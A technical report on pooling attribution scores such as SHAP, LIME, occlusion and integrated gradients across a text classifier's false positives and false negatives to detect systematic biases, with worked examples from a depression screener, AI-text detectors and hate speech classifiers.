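# Pooling Explanations of a Classifier's Errors to Find Systematic Biases

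## Classifier errors, attribution scores and the reason for pooling them

Pooling explanations of errors is a way to find out why a program that classifies texts keeps making the same kind of mistake. An analyst gathers texts that the program got wrong, measures how much each word in each text pushed the program toward its answer, and combines the numbers across all the texts. A phrase that pushes the program toward a wrong answer once may be an accident, but if it does so in hundreds of texts, the program has probably learned something false about language, which its developers can test for and try to correct.

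This report covers binary text classifiers, which either flag a text or let it pass. Social media companies use them to catch abuse, schools to catch signs of suicide or violence in what students type, and teachers and editors to catch prose that a language model wrote.

### Scores, thresholds and the four outcomes

Most classifiers first compute a score, often a probability between 0 and 1, that is higher when the text is more likely to belong in the flagged class. The operator picks a threshold, and the classifier flags every text whose score reaches it. Comparing the classifier's decision with the text's true label gives four possible outcomes.

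| | The classifier flags it | The classifier passes it |
|---|---|---|
| The text deserves a flag | True positive | False negative |
| The text deserves to pass | False positive | True negative |

The false positive rate is the share of texts deserving to pass that the classifier flags. The false negative rate is the share of texts deserving a flag that it passes. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, a study of AI-text detectors, write s for the score, τ for the threshold and y = 1 for a text that AI wrote:

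FPR = Pr[s ≥ τ | y = 0]

FNR = Pr[s < τ | y = 1]

As the threshold τ rises, the false positive rate falls or stays the same, while the false negative rate rises or stays the same. An operator who worries more about false accusations than missed cases should therefore set τ high.

Changing the threshold doesn't change how a classifier ranks texts, and the detectors that Jabarian and Imas tested differ widely in how well they rank them. For Pangram, a commercial product, a randomly chosen AI passage outscored a randomly chosen human one at least 99.7% of the time in every genre. For an open-source detector built on the language model RoBERTa, the figure ranged from 40% to 78%, where guessing would give 50%, and no threshold can make up for a ranking that poor. A good classifier can have the same problem on a smaller scale. If it scores harmless diary-like posts above harmless posts about football,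 the diary-like posts will be the first to cross any threshold its operator chooses.

A classifier with a low false positive rate can still raise many false alarms. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 posts come from people at risk, and the classifier has a false positive rate of 2% and a false negative rate of 20%. It correctly flags 800 posts and wrongly flags 1,980, so about seven in ten of its flags are mistakes.

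### What false positives cost

Schools have seen similar proportions. The monitoring company Gaggle alerted the school district of Lawrence, Kansas, to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months, and officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, according to *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025), an Associated Press report. More than 200 of the false alarms came from homework. One former student said the software had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay because it contained the words "mental health". In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalizations, though the report does not specify how many of those were mistaken. Lawrence officials say the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence, so making it less sensitive could mean missing some of these. *School-Based Online Surveillance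 of Youth* (O'Daffer and Bloss, 2025) examined the websites of 14 monitoring companies and found that ten advertise automated flagging by AI but only six advertise a human review team.

The usual harm from AI-text detectors is an accusation of cheating. A teacher in Maryland marked down a 17-year-old's assignment about the music she listens to after a detector gave a 30.76% probability of AI use, according to NPR's *Teachers are using software to see if students used AI* (2025). The student's mother told NPR that after a meeting about two months later, the teacher no longer believed the student had used AI.

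Meta's AI moderation has deleted Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake, and the only appeal is often to more AI (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*). By June 2026, large language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of Meta's review requests, according to *Financial Times* figures cited in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (Wallace, 2026). Meta told the newspaper that its models make 13% fewer errors than human reviewers. But even when the total number of errors falls, the remaining errors can become more concentrated in one kind of writing.

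Writers who say that detectors falsely flagged them are left wondering what triggered the result, as Johnston (2026) reported in *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* Attribution scores are an attempt to identify the trigger.

### Attribution scores

An attribution score measures how far one word or feature pushed the classifier's output up or down on one text. The full set of scores for that text is its local explanation. Methods differ in how they arrive at the numbers (SHAP estimates the Shapley values described below, while LIME fits a simple linear model to the outputs on altered copies of the text), but many of them share one form. Lundberg and Lee (2017), who introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, named that form additive feature attribution. For a text x with d words, it aims at

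f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d

Here f(x) is the classifier's output, φ₁ to φ_d are the scores of the words, and φ₀ is the base value to which those scores are added. The base value may be the output on a text with every word blanked out or the average output over many texts. The equation is called the additive property because the base value and all the scores add up to the output. SHAP scores have this property by definition, while LIME scores have it only approximately.

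Many sets of numbers would add up correctly, so there has to be a rule for dividing the total. The usual one comes from Lloyd Shapley, who in 1953 worked out how to share the joint winnings of a cooperative game among its players. In a text, the words take the place of the players and the classifier's output takes the place of the winnings. The Shapley value of word i is

φᵢ = Σ over all S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

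N is the set of all d words, S is any selection of them that leaves out word i, and v(S) is the classifier's output when it has only the words in S, measured from the base value. The bracket on the right is the change in output when word i is added to S. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, explain the weight in front of the bracket as a probability. If the words enter the text one at a time in random order, the weight is the chance that exactly the words in S come before word i. The Shapley value is therefore the average change a word makes when it enters, over all possible orders.

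The order in which words are added matters because words interact. For example, a classifier might output 1 if a text contains both "hurt" and "you", and 0 otherwise. If the text starts with neither word, the word added second gets all the credit, so each word scores ½ on average over the two possible orders. If the text already contains "hurt", the final output is the same, but "you" scores 1 and "hurt" scores 0. Sarpong and Commey use the algebraic version of this example to make the point that both answers are correct for their respective starting points. A score is meaningful only once the analyst has stated the base value and what the classifier receives in place of a missing word.

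Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only scores that combine the additive property with two other requirements. A missing word must score zero, and a word's score must not fall if a change to the model does not reduce the word's contribution, whatever other words are present. The proof determines how to divide the credit once the analyst has defined v(S), but not how to define it.

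### One post through the example screener

The example screener is an invented classifier that flags posts by people at risk of depression. It works in log-odds, which can sensibly be added. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. Log-odds of 0 mean a probability of 0.5, negative values mean a lower probability, and positive values mean a higher one. The probability for log-odds L is 1/(1 + e^(−L)).

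A student who is not at risk writes, "I can't sleep and my exams are next week". The screener treats "can't sleep" as a single feature, and words missing from the table get a score of zero.

| | Score | Running total | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base value | | −2.0 | 0.12 |
| "I" | +0.5 | −1.5 | 0.18 |
| "my" | +0.4 | −1.1 | 0.25 |
| "can't sleep" | +1.6 | +0.5 | 0.62 |
| "exams" | −0.3 | +0.2 | 0.55 |

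The screener's threshold is a probability of 0.5, so it flags the post, which is a false positive. Without the two first-person words, the total would be −0.7, a probability of 0.33, and the post would pass.

Each word here adds the same amount to the log-odds whatever the other words are, so its Shapley value is its weight, and the order of the rows does not matter. A word's effect on the probability, however, depends on the other words. The two first-person words together add 0.9 to the log-odds, which raises the probability for this post by 22 percentage points. In a post with log-odds of −5.0 without them, the same 0.9 would raise the probability by about one point. Explaining probabilities therefore gives scores on a different scale from explaining log-odds, even for the same model and text.

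### Why one explanation proves little

The table does not establish that the screener has a problem with first-person writing. Removing "can't sleep" and leaving the pronouns in lowers the total to −1.4, a probability of 0.20. Removing only "my" lowers it to −0.2, a probability of 0.45. Removing any one of the three features that push the total upward is enough to keep the post from being flagged, and the strongest of them, sleeplessness, is a reasonable feature for a depression screener to use.

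The base value is −2.0 and the threshold is 0, so the scores in every flagged post must add up to at least +2.0. An analyst who examines a false positive will therefore always find words with positive scores to blame for the error. But the word "I" also scores +0.5 in true positives, where it contributes to the correct classification.

In real classifiers, a word's score also changes with its surroundings. Ghosh (2025), in *Explaining News Bias Detection*, computed SHAP scores for two models that flag biased sentences in news articles. In one model, "illegal" scored 0.35 in true positives and 0.14 in false positives, on the probability scale. Explaining a single sentence would not have revealed this difference.

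Some questions about a classifier's errors can be answered only by examining many of them together. If first-person words contribute strongly to the flag in most false positives, and much less to the scores of harmless posts that pass, chance is a poor explanation. Anyone with new posts can then test the prediction that the screener wrongly flags harmless posts more often when their authors write about themselves. Combining explanations of single cases is an established use of attribution scores. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes a general view of a model's important features as one of the things that many local explanations provide.

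Ghosh's study is a small example, with 37 false positives from one model and 12 from the other. In the first model, emotional and judgmental words dominated the highest-scoring words almost as much in false positives as in true positives, and Ghosh concludes that the model mistakes emotional tone for bias. That is plausible, but 37 sentences are few, and the appendix describes function words and words about time as dominant in the same model's false positives. Ghosh reports false positive rates of 15.6% and 5.7%, which equal the shares of false positives among the sentences chosen for explanation (37 of 237 and 12 of 212). The study's accuracy, precision and recall imply that the models wrongly flagged roughly 8% and 3% of all unbiased sentences.

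### Systematic bias, random error and unfairness

A systematic bias is a learned pattern that pushes the classifier toward the wrong label on a recognisable kind of text. Recognisable means that someone must be able to say beforehand which texts are at risk of being mislabelled. Random errors cannot be predicted in this way. They come from scattered causes, such as an ambiguous sentence or an odd word, and a model trained on a different sample of texts would make different ones.

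Brazilian prosecutors relied on the same distinction during the 2026 presidential election. Meta blamed technical errors for problems that included restrictions on President Lula's accounts. Wallace reports that the electoral prosecutor's office argued that the errors varied by candidate, which undermined Meta's explanation. The dispute extended beyond text classifiers to machine translation and limits on sharing, but the same reasoning applies to a classifier whose errors follow a pattern, because an explanation of those errors has to account for the pattern.

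A bias can produce both false positives and false negatives. If someone at risk writes "Can't sleep again", without a pronoun, the example screener gives a total of −0.4, or a probability of 0.40, and doesn't flag them. The weight on first-person words that causes false positives among students with exams also contributes to false negatives among people who leave those words out.

A classifier that is unfair to a social group has a systematic bias on a recognisable set of texts, those by or about that group. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, measure this unfairness in hate speech detection at two levels. Over a set of comments, they compute the false positive rate for each group and add up how far each rate is from the average. On a single comment, they replace the words that name the group with those for another group and record how much the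 output changes. For a classifier they trained from the language model BERT, the summed gaps in false positive rates were 0.03 percentage points for gender and 5.77 for religion, so a model can look fair on one attribute and not on another.

First-person words don't name any group, but a bias against them is unfair to a group whose members write about themselves more than others do. Word scores alone can't show whether this is happening, because it depends on who wrote the texts. The same problem arises with AI-text detectors. A student in Ohio whose first language is Mandarin told NPR that his limited vocabulary makes him repeat words, and that his writing can look like AI as a result. Pooled scores could reveal whether a detector penalises repetition, but not whether the penalty falls mainly on non-native speakers. NPR describes the research on that question so far as limited and contradictory.

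## Choosing the errors to study and the texts to compare them with

An analysis of errors needs labelled texts that the classifier was not trained on. A classifier can memorise its training texts, and the few it still gets wrong are a poor guide to its mistakes on new texts. The analyst runs the classifier on held-out texts at the threshold its operator uses, records each text's score, and sorts the texts into true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives.

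In *Multi-resolution Interpretation and Diagnostics Tool for Natural Language Classifiers*, Jalali, Zhou and Yu (2023) studied both kinds of error made by a neural network that flags complaints among Yelp reviews. On 7,000 held-out reviews, the network wrongly flagged 195 (false positives) and missed 177 complaints (false negatives). The researchers had picked equal numbers of complaints and other reviews, so about half of the held-out reviews were complaints and there were plenty of both errors to study. In an inbox where complaints are rare, false positives would far outnumber false negatives.

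Keeping one copy of each message before counting errors prevents duplicates from distorting the results. If 40 of 200 false positives are the same chain message with a name changed, its words will dominate any average, and the analyst will count one mistake 40 times.

The threshold decides which texts count as errors, but it doesn't affect the attribution scores. The student's post about exams has a probability of 0.55, so raising the threshold to 0.6 would make it a true negative without changing its scores. A pattern that disappears when the threshold moves slightly probably comes from a few posts near the threshold, so it is worth repeating the sort at a slightly different value.

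Errors also differ in how far they lie from the threshold. The Yelp network gave a favourable review that called a restaurant "non stuffy" a 0.52 probability of being unfavourable. It gave 0.93 to another favourable review, which praised a nail salon but found its way of taking payment unprofessional. A slightly different training run might well have classified the first review correctly, but would have been less likely to correct the second. Confident errors are therefore a better place to look for a learned pattern. They are also a good place to look for doubtful labels. The network gave 0.81 to a review by someone who had found an eviction notice on a restaurant's door. The review was labelled favourable because its writer had given four or five stars, which would be hard to guess from the text.

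### Errors made by the annotators

Some apparent errors are texts that the classifier got right and the annotators got wrong. Even a small share of wrong labels can produce many of these. Suppose that 4% of the labels in a set of 10,000 texts are wrong, and that the classifier is right about 95% of the texts, regardless of whether their labels are correct. The classifier is then wrong about 480 correctly labeled texts and right about 380 mislabeled ones. All 860 look like classifier errors, but 44% of them are annotation errors. If the classifier were right about 98% of the texts, that share would be 67%.

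*Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar share in HateXplain, a public dataset of posts that crowdworkers labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal. The paper's classifier disagreed with the labels on 597 of 1,922 test posts. Two researchers with experience of hate speech detection independently reviewed those 597 posts and found problematic labels on 335 of them (56%). Some posts labelled normal contained derogatory language about a group, and some labelled hate speech had no clear target. Leaving out the 335 posts raised the classifier's accuracy from 0.696 to 0.814.

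The rise in accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks, because leaving out texts that a classifier got wrong always raises its accuracy. The reviewers examined only posts on which the classifier and the label disagreed, so the other 1,325 posts may contain labels that are just as doubtful. Eilertsen and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the disputed labels may reflect legitimate disagreement.

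In *Digital Guardians* (2025), four annotators relabelled 91 reader comments from the test set of a German hate speech dataset. This check did not start from one classifier's errors. Individual annotators disagreed with the original label in 16 to 26 cases, but all four agreed that it was wrong in only 5. Most of the disputed labels were therefore arguable rather than plainly wrong.

Classifiers do worse on texts that annotators disagree about. In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) had three native speakers judge whether each of 6,731 Arabic YouTube comments was sexist. The stronger models in the study disagreed with the majority on 30–45% of the comments that had split the annotators, and on 9–23% of the unanimous ones. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) found a similar gap in HateXplain, where a standard classifier was right on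 about 80% of unanimous posts and 58% of the rest. The classifier was also often confident when wrong. On posts that had split the annotators between hateful and offensive, its wrong answers had an average confidence of 0.71.

Muhumuza and colleagues doubt that carelessness explains these splits. HateXplain's annotators highlighted the words behind their choices, and those who disagreed about whether a post was hateful or offensive had mostly highlighted overlapping words. They seem to have read the posts the same way but differed on when to call one hateful. On this view, many of the 335 labels may be defensible judgements that the two reviewers did not share. However, the highlighting evidence covers only posts that no annotator called normal, and a classifier that flags both hateful and offensive posts does not need to tell them apart. In 545 of the 950 disputed test posts, at least one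 annotator chose normal, so the dispute was about whether to flag the post.

An analyst should move clearly mislabelled texts to the correct outcome and study contested ones separately. A mislabelled false positive is really a true positive, and its highest-scoring words may be the ones that should score high. Reviewers should judge a mix of misclassified and correctly classified texts without seeing the classifier's output or the attribution scores, because a highlighted slur or pronoun can sway them. Errors on texts that all annotators labelled the same way are the strongest evidence. Among the comments that only the language model GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly flagged as sexist, Bazaid and Zubiaga counted 35 that gave religious or modesty advice, and all three annotators had labelled 23 of these as not sexist.

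For some tasks, rereading the text can't settle the label. For example, whether the writer of a post is at risk of depression is a fact about the person, so checking it takes a clinical assessment.

### Keeping half of the errors for confirmation

Once the labels are settled, the analyst randomly divides the errors into a discovery half and a confirmation half, and does the same with the comparison texts. When an analyst ranks thousands of words by their pooled scores, the top word's score will tend to be inflated by chance. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, simulated an extreme version of this problem by picking the largest of several noisy measurements when there was no real signal. The usual 90% confidence interval for that measurement contained the true value in fewer than 1% of 2,000 simulated datasets.

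A word that stands out by chance in the discovery half is unlikely to stand out again in the confirmation half, which the analyst hasn't examined. The analyst can therefore explore the discovery half in any way, including by browsing, and ordinary statistics will still be valid on the confirmation half. However, each step uses only half of the data.

*How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) recommends an even split by default and allows the second half to be used only once. Following that rule can require collecting new data. In one experiment, the team sorted survey answers into topics using the first half, then found that some of their topic names didn't fit the second half. Renaming the topics then would have defeated the purpose of the split, so they ran the survey again with 1,000 new respondents.

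If the errors are split into one half for discovery and one for confirmation, posts by the same writer should go into the same half, or the confirmation will partly repeat the discovery. Small studies may have too few errors to split. Ghosh's 37 false positives would leave 18 or 19 in each half, so it would be better to use all of them for discovery and collect new errors for confirmation.

*Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated* (2023) disputes the general rule against reusing data, arguing that the reasoning is circular only when the same result both suggests a hypothesis and counts as additional support for it. Even by this narrower standard, if a high pooled score for first-person words is the reason for suspecting a bias, the same score on the same posts can't confirm it.

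### The selection effect

Splitting the data does not remove a distortion that is present in both halves. The classifier's output determines which texts become false positives, and the attribution scores add up to that output. The example screener flags a post only if its scores total at least 2.0, so the average total is at least 2.0 among false positives and below 2.0 among false negatives. The average total is the sum of every word's average score, counting a word as zero in posts where it is absent. At least one word must therefore have a higher average score in the false positives, whether the screener's weights are ideal or random. The same is true when false positives are compared with true negatives, which also total less than 2.0.

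Neufeld and colleagues describe a similar problem in cell biology. Researchers sort cells into types by the activity of their genes, then test which genes differ between the types. Setting some cells aside does not help, because the researchers must also sort those cells by their own gene activity. Similarly, a held-out post becomes a false positive because its own scores add up to enough for the classifier to label it positive.

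Reading only the errors can also mislead. Jalali and colleagues start from the idea that words pushing toward "complaint" cause the false positives, but such words push every flagged review over the threshold, including the real complaints. They also found that in its false positives the network often failed to account for negation, as with "non stuffy". This is a plausible weakness, but to establish it they would have needed to know how often the network handles negated complaints correctly.

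### Three comparison groups

The options can be compared exactly using a simplified screener with three features, worth +1.0 each: "can't sleep", "hopeless" and first-person wording. Its base value is −2.0, so it flags every post that contains at least two of them. The test set has 1,000 posts by people at risk and 1,000 harmless ones. Each symptom phrase is evidence of risk because it occurs in 30% of the at-risk posts and 10% of the harmless ones. First-person wording occurs in half of each group, so it is not evidence of risk. The features occur independently of one another.

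This screener wrongly flags 100 harmless posts. The average scores are:

| | False positives (100) | True negatives (900) | All posts (2,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person wording | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| "can't sleep" | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| "hopeless" | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Total | 2.05 | 0.55 | 0.90 |

True negatives have the same label as false positives but a different output, so they are the natural group for finding out what separates the harmless posts that the screener flags from those it passes. Here the gap between the two groups is 0.50 for all three features, so it does not distinguish the symptom phrases, which deserve a positive weight, from first-person wording, which deserves none. A gap shows that the screener uses a feature, but not that it is wrong to do so. The absence of a gap is more informative. Selection favours features that push toward a flag, so a feature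 that scores no higher in the false positives is probably not what separates them from the true negatives, though it may still push all harmless posts toward a flag equally.

Comparing the errors with all texts shows whether a feature matters more in the errors than it does in general. If there is no gap, the screener relies on the feature to the same extent everywhere, but the size of any gap depends partly on the mix of texts. In the table, the gap is 0.45 for first-person wording and 0.35 for each of the two symptom phrases, which seems to correctly identify first-person wording as the cause of the errors. But if only 1% of the posts came from people at risk, as might happen on a real platform, all three gaps would be about 0.45. The selection effect also affects this comparison, since most of the texts fall below the threshold.

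True positives with similar scores have the same output as the false positives and a different label. They show whether harmless posts reach a given score by a different route from posts that deserve it. In the simplified screener, 95 false positives and 255 true positives have a total of exactly 2.0:

| | False positives (95) | True positives (255) |
|---|---|---|
| First-person wording | 0.95 | 0.82 |
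| "can't sleep" | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| "hopeless" | 0.53 | 0.59 |

Because the totals are equal, the gaps sum to zero, so if one feature scores higher in the false positives, others must score lower. First-person wording is higher by 0.12 and each symptom phrase is lower by 0.06, so the sign of the gap separates the useless feature from the useful ones.

Totals rarely match exactly in real data, but an analyst can pair each false positive with the true positive whose score is closest. The pairing should use the scale that the attribution scores explain, such as log-odds. Without pairing, a selection effect would return in the opposite direction, because true positives usually have higher scores than false positives and so tend to have higher attributions.

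The size of a matched gap is a poor measure of harm. Without the contribution of first-person wording, the screener would not flag 90 of its 100 false positives. The gap is only 0.12 because the screener also depends on this feature for most of its correct flags, and would lose 210 of its 300 true positives without it. If a feature contributes equally to right and wrong flags, the gap is zero, even though the feature may cause many false alarms. A matched comparison can therefore give reason to suspect a feature, but it can't show that the feature is harmless.

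### Why shuffling the outcomes does not help

A common way to check a gap is a permutation test. The analyst randomly labels 100 of the 1,000 harmless posts "false positive" and the other 900 "true negative", then measures the gap again. Repeating this thousands of times shows how large a gap chance alone tends to produce. A gap of 0.50 would almost never occur by chance, so it would be strong evidence that "can't sleep" is associated with false positives.

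However, the screener could never have produced the shuffled groups. Their false positives have an average total of about 0.70, whereas every real false positive must total at least 2.0. The test correctly rules out chance as the cause of the gap, but it doesn't show that the cause was selection. Confidence intervals for pooled scores have the same limitation.

Shuffling works properly on the 350 matched posts because the true label defines the two groups and every post keeps its total of 2.0 whichever group it is shuffled into. A gap of 0.12 for first-person wording would appear in fewer than one in a hundred shuffles, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Selection on the total can't explain the gap either. False positives and true negatives can't be matched this way because the threshold separates their scores. The closest substitute is to compare posts just above the threshold with posts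 just below it, which gives information only about borderline errors.

An analyst can also avoid selecting on the classifier's output by grouping texts by their content. *TACRED Revisited* (2020), a study of programs that identify how two people or things named in a sentence are related, grouped all the texts that met some condition, whether the program had got them right or wrong. It then checked whether each group's error rate was above average. Counting what the errors contain doesn't show how often texts of each kind go wrong, as Bazaid and Zubiaga point out about their own analysis of 245 errors. The simplified screener flags 19% of harmless posts with first-person wording and 1% of those without it. It flags 55% of harmless posts with "can't sleep" and 5% of those without it. These rates show whose harmless posts are wrongly flagged more often, but the analyst also needs the at-risk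 posts to see that only one of the two features is useless as evidence.

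## Computing the attribution scores

Most attribution methods estimate how a classifier's output would change if a word were missing. They differ in what they replace the word with, how many other words they remove with it, and whether they need access to the model's internals. Occlusion, SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients can all recover the example screener's weights, because its words don't interact. The four methods can produce different scores when words interact, as they do in real classifiers.

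### Four ways to score a word

Occlusion is the simplest method. The analyst blanks out each word in turn, runs the classifier again and records how far its score falls. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) applied this procedure to words, phrases and the internal units of neural networks. A text of 100 words takes 101 runs, including one on the original text. The analyst needs only the classifier's score.

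SHAP removes words in many combinations, because a Shapley value averages a word's effect over all of them. A text of 20 words has about a million combinations, so SHAP needs shortcuts. One of these, Kernel SHAP, runs the classifier on a sample of incomplete copies of the text and fits a linear formula to the outputs, with one coefficient per word. Lundberg and Lee proved that with all the copies the coefficients equal the Shapley values, provided that a copy keeping k of the d words gets the weight

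(d − 1) / [ C(d, k) × k × (d − k) ]

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from d. Copies that keep almost every word or almost none get the most weight.

Another shortcut, Partition SHAP, arranges the text's tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model processes) in a tree. It splits the credit between the main branches, then splits each branch's share in the same way until it reaches single tokens. According to SHAP's documentation, the number of runs needed for an exact calculation grows with the square of the text's length for Partition SHAP if the tree is balanced, but exponentially for Kernel SHAP. Both methods need only the classifier's output.

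LIME, described in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), also fits a linear formula to incomplete copies of the text. It removes random sets of words, records the classifier's probability for each copy, and gives more weight to copies closer to the original. It then picks the K words that best account for these probabilities and uses their coefficients as scores. With 5,000 copies, explaining a classifier made of 1,000 decision trees took under three seconds on a laptop.

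LIME gives words outside the top K a score of zero, so a pronoun with a small effect in every text may score zero in most of them unless K is high. LIME also removes every occurrence of a word at once and gives a word such as "I" a single score per text. Occlusion and SHAP usually score each occurrence separately, so the analyst must add these scores before comparing them with LIME's.

Integrated gradients needs access to the inside of the model. A neural network turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the gradient measures how fast the output changes as those numbers change. The gradient at the original text can miss an important word, because the output of a classifier that is already certain may be flat there. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, solve this by starting from a blank text x′ and moving in a straight line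 to the real text x, collecting gradients along the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

F is the classifier's output, i indexes one number in an embedding, and α runs from 0 at the blank text to 1 at the real one. The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the outputs for the real text and the blank one. Using 20 to 300 steps usually brings the total within 5% of that difference, and the analyst should add steps if the gap is larger. On a classifier that predicts what kind of answer a question calls for, the method revealed that the name "charles" was a trigger for the "yes or no" answer type.

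The methods part ways when words interact. Suppose that a classifier outputs 1 or 0 for a text of two words and 0 for a blank text. Each word then gets the following score:

| | Occlusion | Shapley value | LIME, all copies weighted equally | LIME, nearly all weight on close copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output is 1 only if both words are present | 1 | ½ | ½ | about 1 |
| Output is 1 if either word is present | 0 | ½ | ½ | about 0 |

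The problem in the second row can hide a bias against personal writing. If a post contains "I", "my" and "me", and any one of them is enough to trigger the classifier, occluding them one at a time gives each a score of zero. Blanking out all three together reveals the effect.

Integrated gradients can differ from Shapley values too. For a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the smaller input, while Shapley values split the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one answer over the other is somewhat subjective.

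Wang and colleagues timed the methods on 200 comments, using BERT and Qwen3-4B, a language model with about four billion parameters:

| | Access needed | Seconds per comment, BERT | Seconds per comment, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Output only | 0.33 | 4.20 |
| Kernel SHAP | Output only | 0.14 | 1.37 |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients | 0.06 | 1.78 |

At these speeds, occlusion on Qwen3-4B would take about 2.3 hours for 1,000 errors and 1,000 comparison texts. Integrated gradients was faster but used 102 gigabytes of memory, compared with 16 for occlusion. Kernel SHAP was suspiciously fast. Occlusion runs the model about once per token, so Kernel SHAP probably used fewer copies of each comment than the comment had tokens, which is too few to determine a separate score for each token.

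### Choices that change the scores

The scores depend on what the analyst treats as a blank text. Sundararajan and colleagues set every embedding to zero. Other options are the mask token, which BERT learned to treat as a missing word, and the padding token, which fills up short texts. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) found that a blank text of up to 100 mask tokens gave an output of 0.07, while padding tokens gave 1.12. The output for padding therefore already favored one class, and the scores would explain only the rest of the output. Models that generate text from left to right have no mask token, as *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out, so they never learned to treat zeros or padding as missing information.

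Some versions of SHAP start from the average text instead of a blank one, which can make a bias that affects almost every post look small. For a linear classifier, Lundberg and Lee give the score of feature j as its weight times (xⱼ − the average of xⱼ). In the example screener, "I" has a weight of +0.5. If 80% of posts contain "I", it scores only +0.1 where it is present and −0.4 where it is absent. The remaining 0.4 of its weight is included in the base value.

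Masking raises similar problems. Deleting a word shifts the words after it, and *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision* (2022) found that this disturbs the model's handling of the remaining words more than substituting an unknown-word token does. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (2020) found that replacing words with zeros gave high scores to punctuation and the word "to". It proposes filling each gap with likely words from a language model and averaging the outputs. SHAP's text tool replaces words with the model's mask token, or with an ellipsis if there is none, and can use a single token or ellipsis for a whole run of masked words.

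Filling gaps with likely words understates the effect of any word that is easy to guess. In *Double Trouble* (2021), BERT's top guess was the original word 49% to 65% of the time, depending on the dataset, and BERT gave those correct guesses an average probability of at least 0.81. In those cases, the replacement mostly restores the original word, so the score reflects at most 19% of the word's effect. A pronoun with an effect of +0.5 would score about +0.1. Pronouns are often easy to guess from context, so this kind of masking is a poor choice for studying personal wording.

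The output scale matters more once the analyst pools the scores. On the probability scale, "I" gets a much smaller score in a confident error than in a borderline one, although the screener gives it the same weight in both, so averages mostly reflect the borderline errors. The scale can also change which feature appears most important and whether its score is positive or negative, according to *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021). Log-odds are usually better for pooling. The original form of LIME explains probabilities, while SHAP explains whatever output the analyst gives it.

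The analyst should also measure every score toward the flag. Some studies measure toward the correct label, which reverses the sign on false positives.

Finally, the analyst has to combine tokens into words. If a model splits "sleepless" into "sleep" (+0.9) and "less" (−0.3), the sum is +0.6 and the maximum is +0.9. Ghosh used sums, which keep the additive property, while *Learning to Explain* (2026) used the maximum. Gradient methods need an earlier step, because they give a separate score for each number in a token's embedding. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) compares two ways to combine the scores u₁ to u_d:

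mean = (u₁ + … + u_d) / d

L2 = √(u₁² + … + u_d²)

For scores of +3 and −3, the mean is 0 and the L2 norm is about 4.2. The L2 norm measures how strongly the model responds to a token, but not the direction of the effect.

### Testing explanations against swapped identity words

Wang and colleagues tested 16 variants of these and related methods on hate speech classifiers. For each comment, they took the strongest score among the words naming a social group as a measure of the classifier's reliance on them, and compared it with the change in output when they swapped the group. If an explanation method works, comments with high reliance should also be the ones whose output changes most. These are the correlations for race in Civil Comments, a dataset of reader comments from news sites:

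| | BERT | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, sign removed | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Occlusion | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Attention | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Attention rollout | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| Attention flow | 0.47 | 0.04 |
| Integrated gradients, L2 | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients, mean | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| Gradient, L2 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Input × gradient, L2 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Input × gradient, mean | 0.30 | 0.17 |
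| DeepLift, L2 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| DeepLift, mean | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| DecompX | 0.40 | not tested |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Progressive inference | not tested | 0.025 |

The attention methods use the weights that determine how much information passes from one token to another in the model. DeepLift compares the network's internal values with those for a reference text, and DecompX breaks the internal values down by token. Progressive inference tracks how the prediction changes as the model processes the text. The test did not include LIME.

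Occlusion probably did well because, like the test, it changes the identity words and reruns the model. Wang and colleagues think the mean-based variants did poorly because they have to get the direction of each word's effect right. Averaging also lets positive and negative numbers within an embedding cancel. The L2 variants avoid both problems, but the test favors them because it measures only the size of the change. Someone studying false positives needs to know whether a word pushed the model toward flagging the text. Ordinary occlusion shows this, and it was among the better methods on both models.

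Standard measures of faithfulness did not identify the best methods for this purpose. Masking the words that DecompX ranked highest changed BERT's predictions more than masking the top-ranked words from any other method, but DecompX's correlation was only 0.40.

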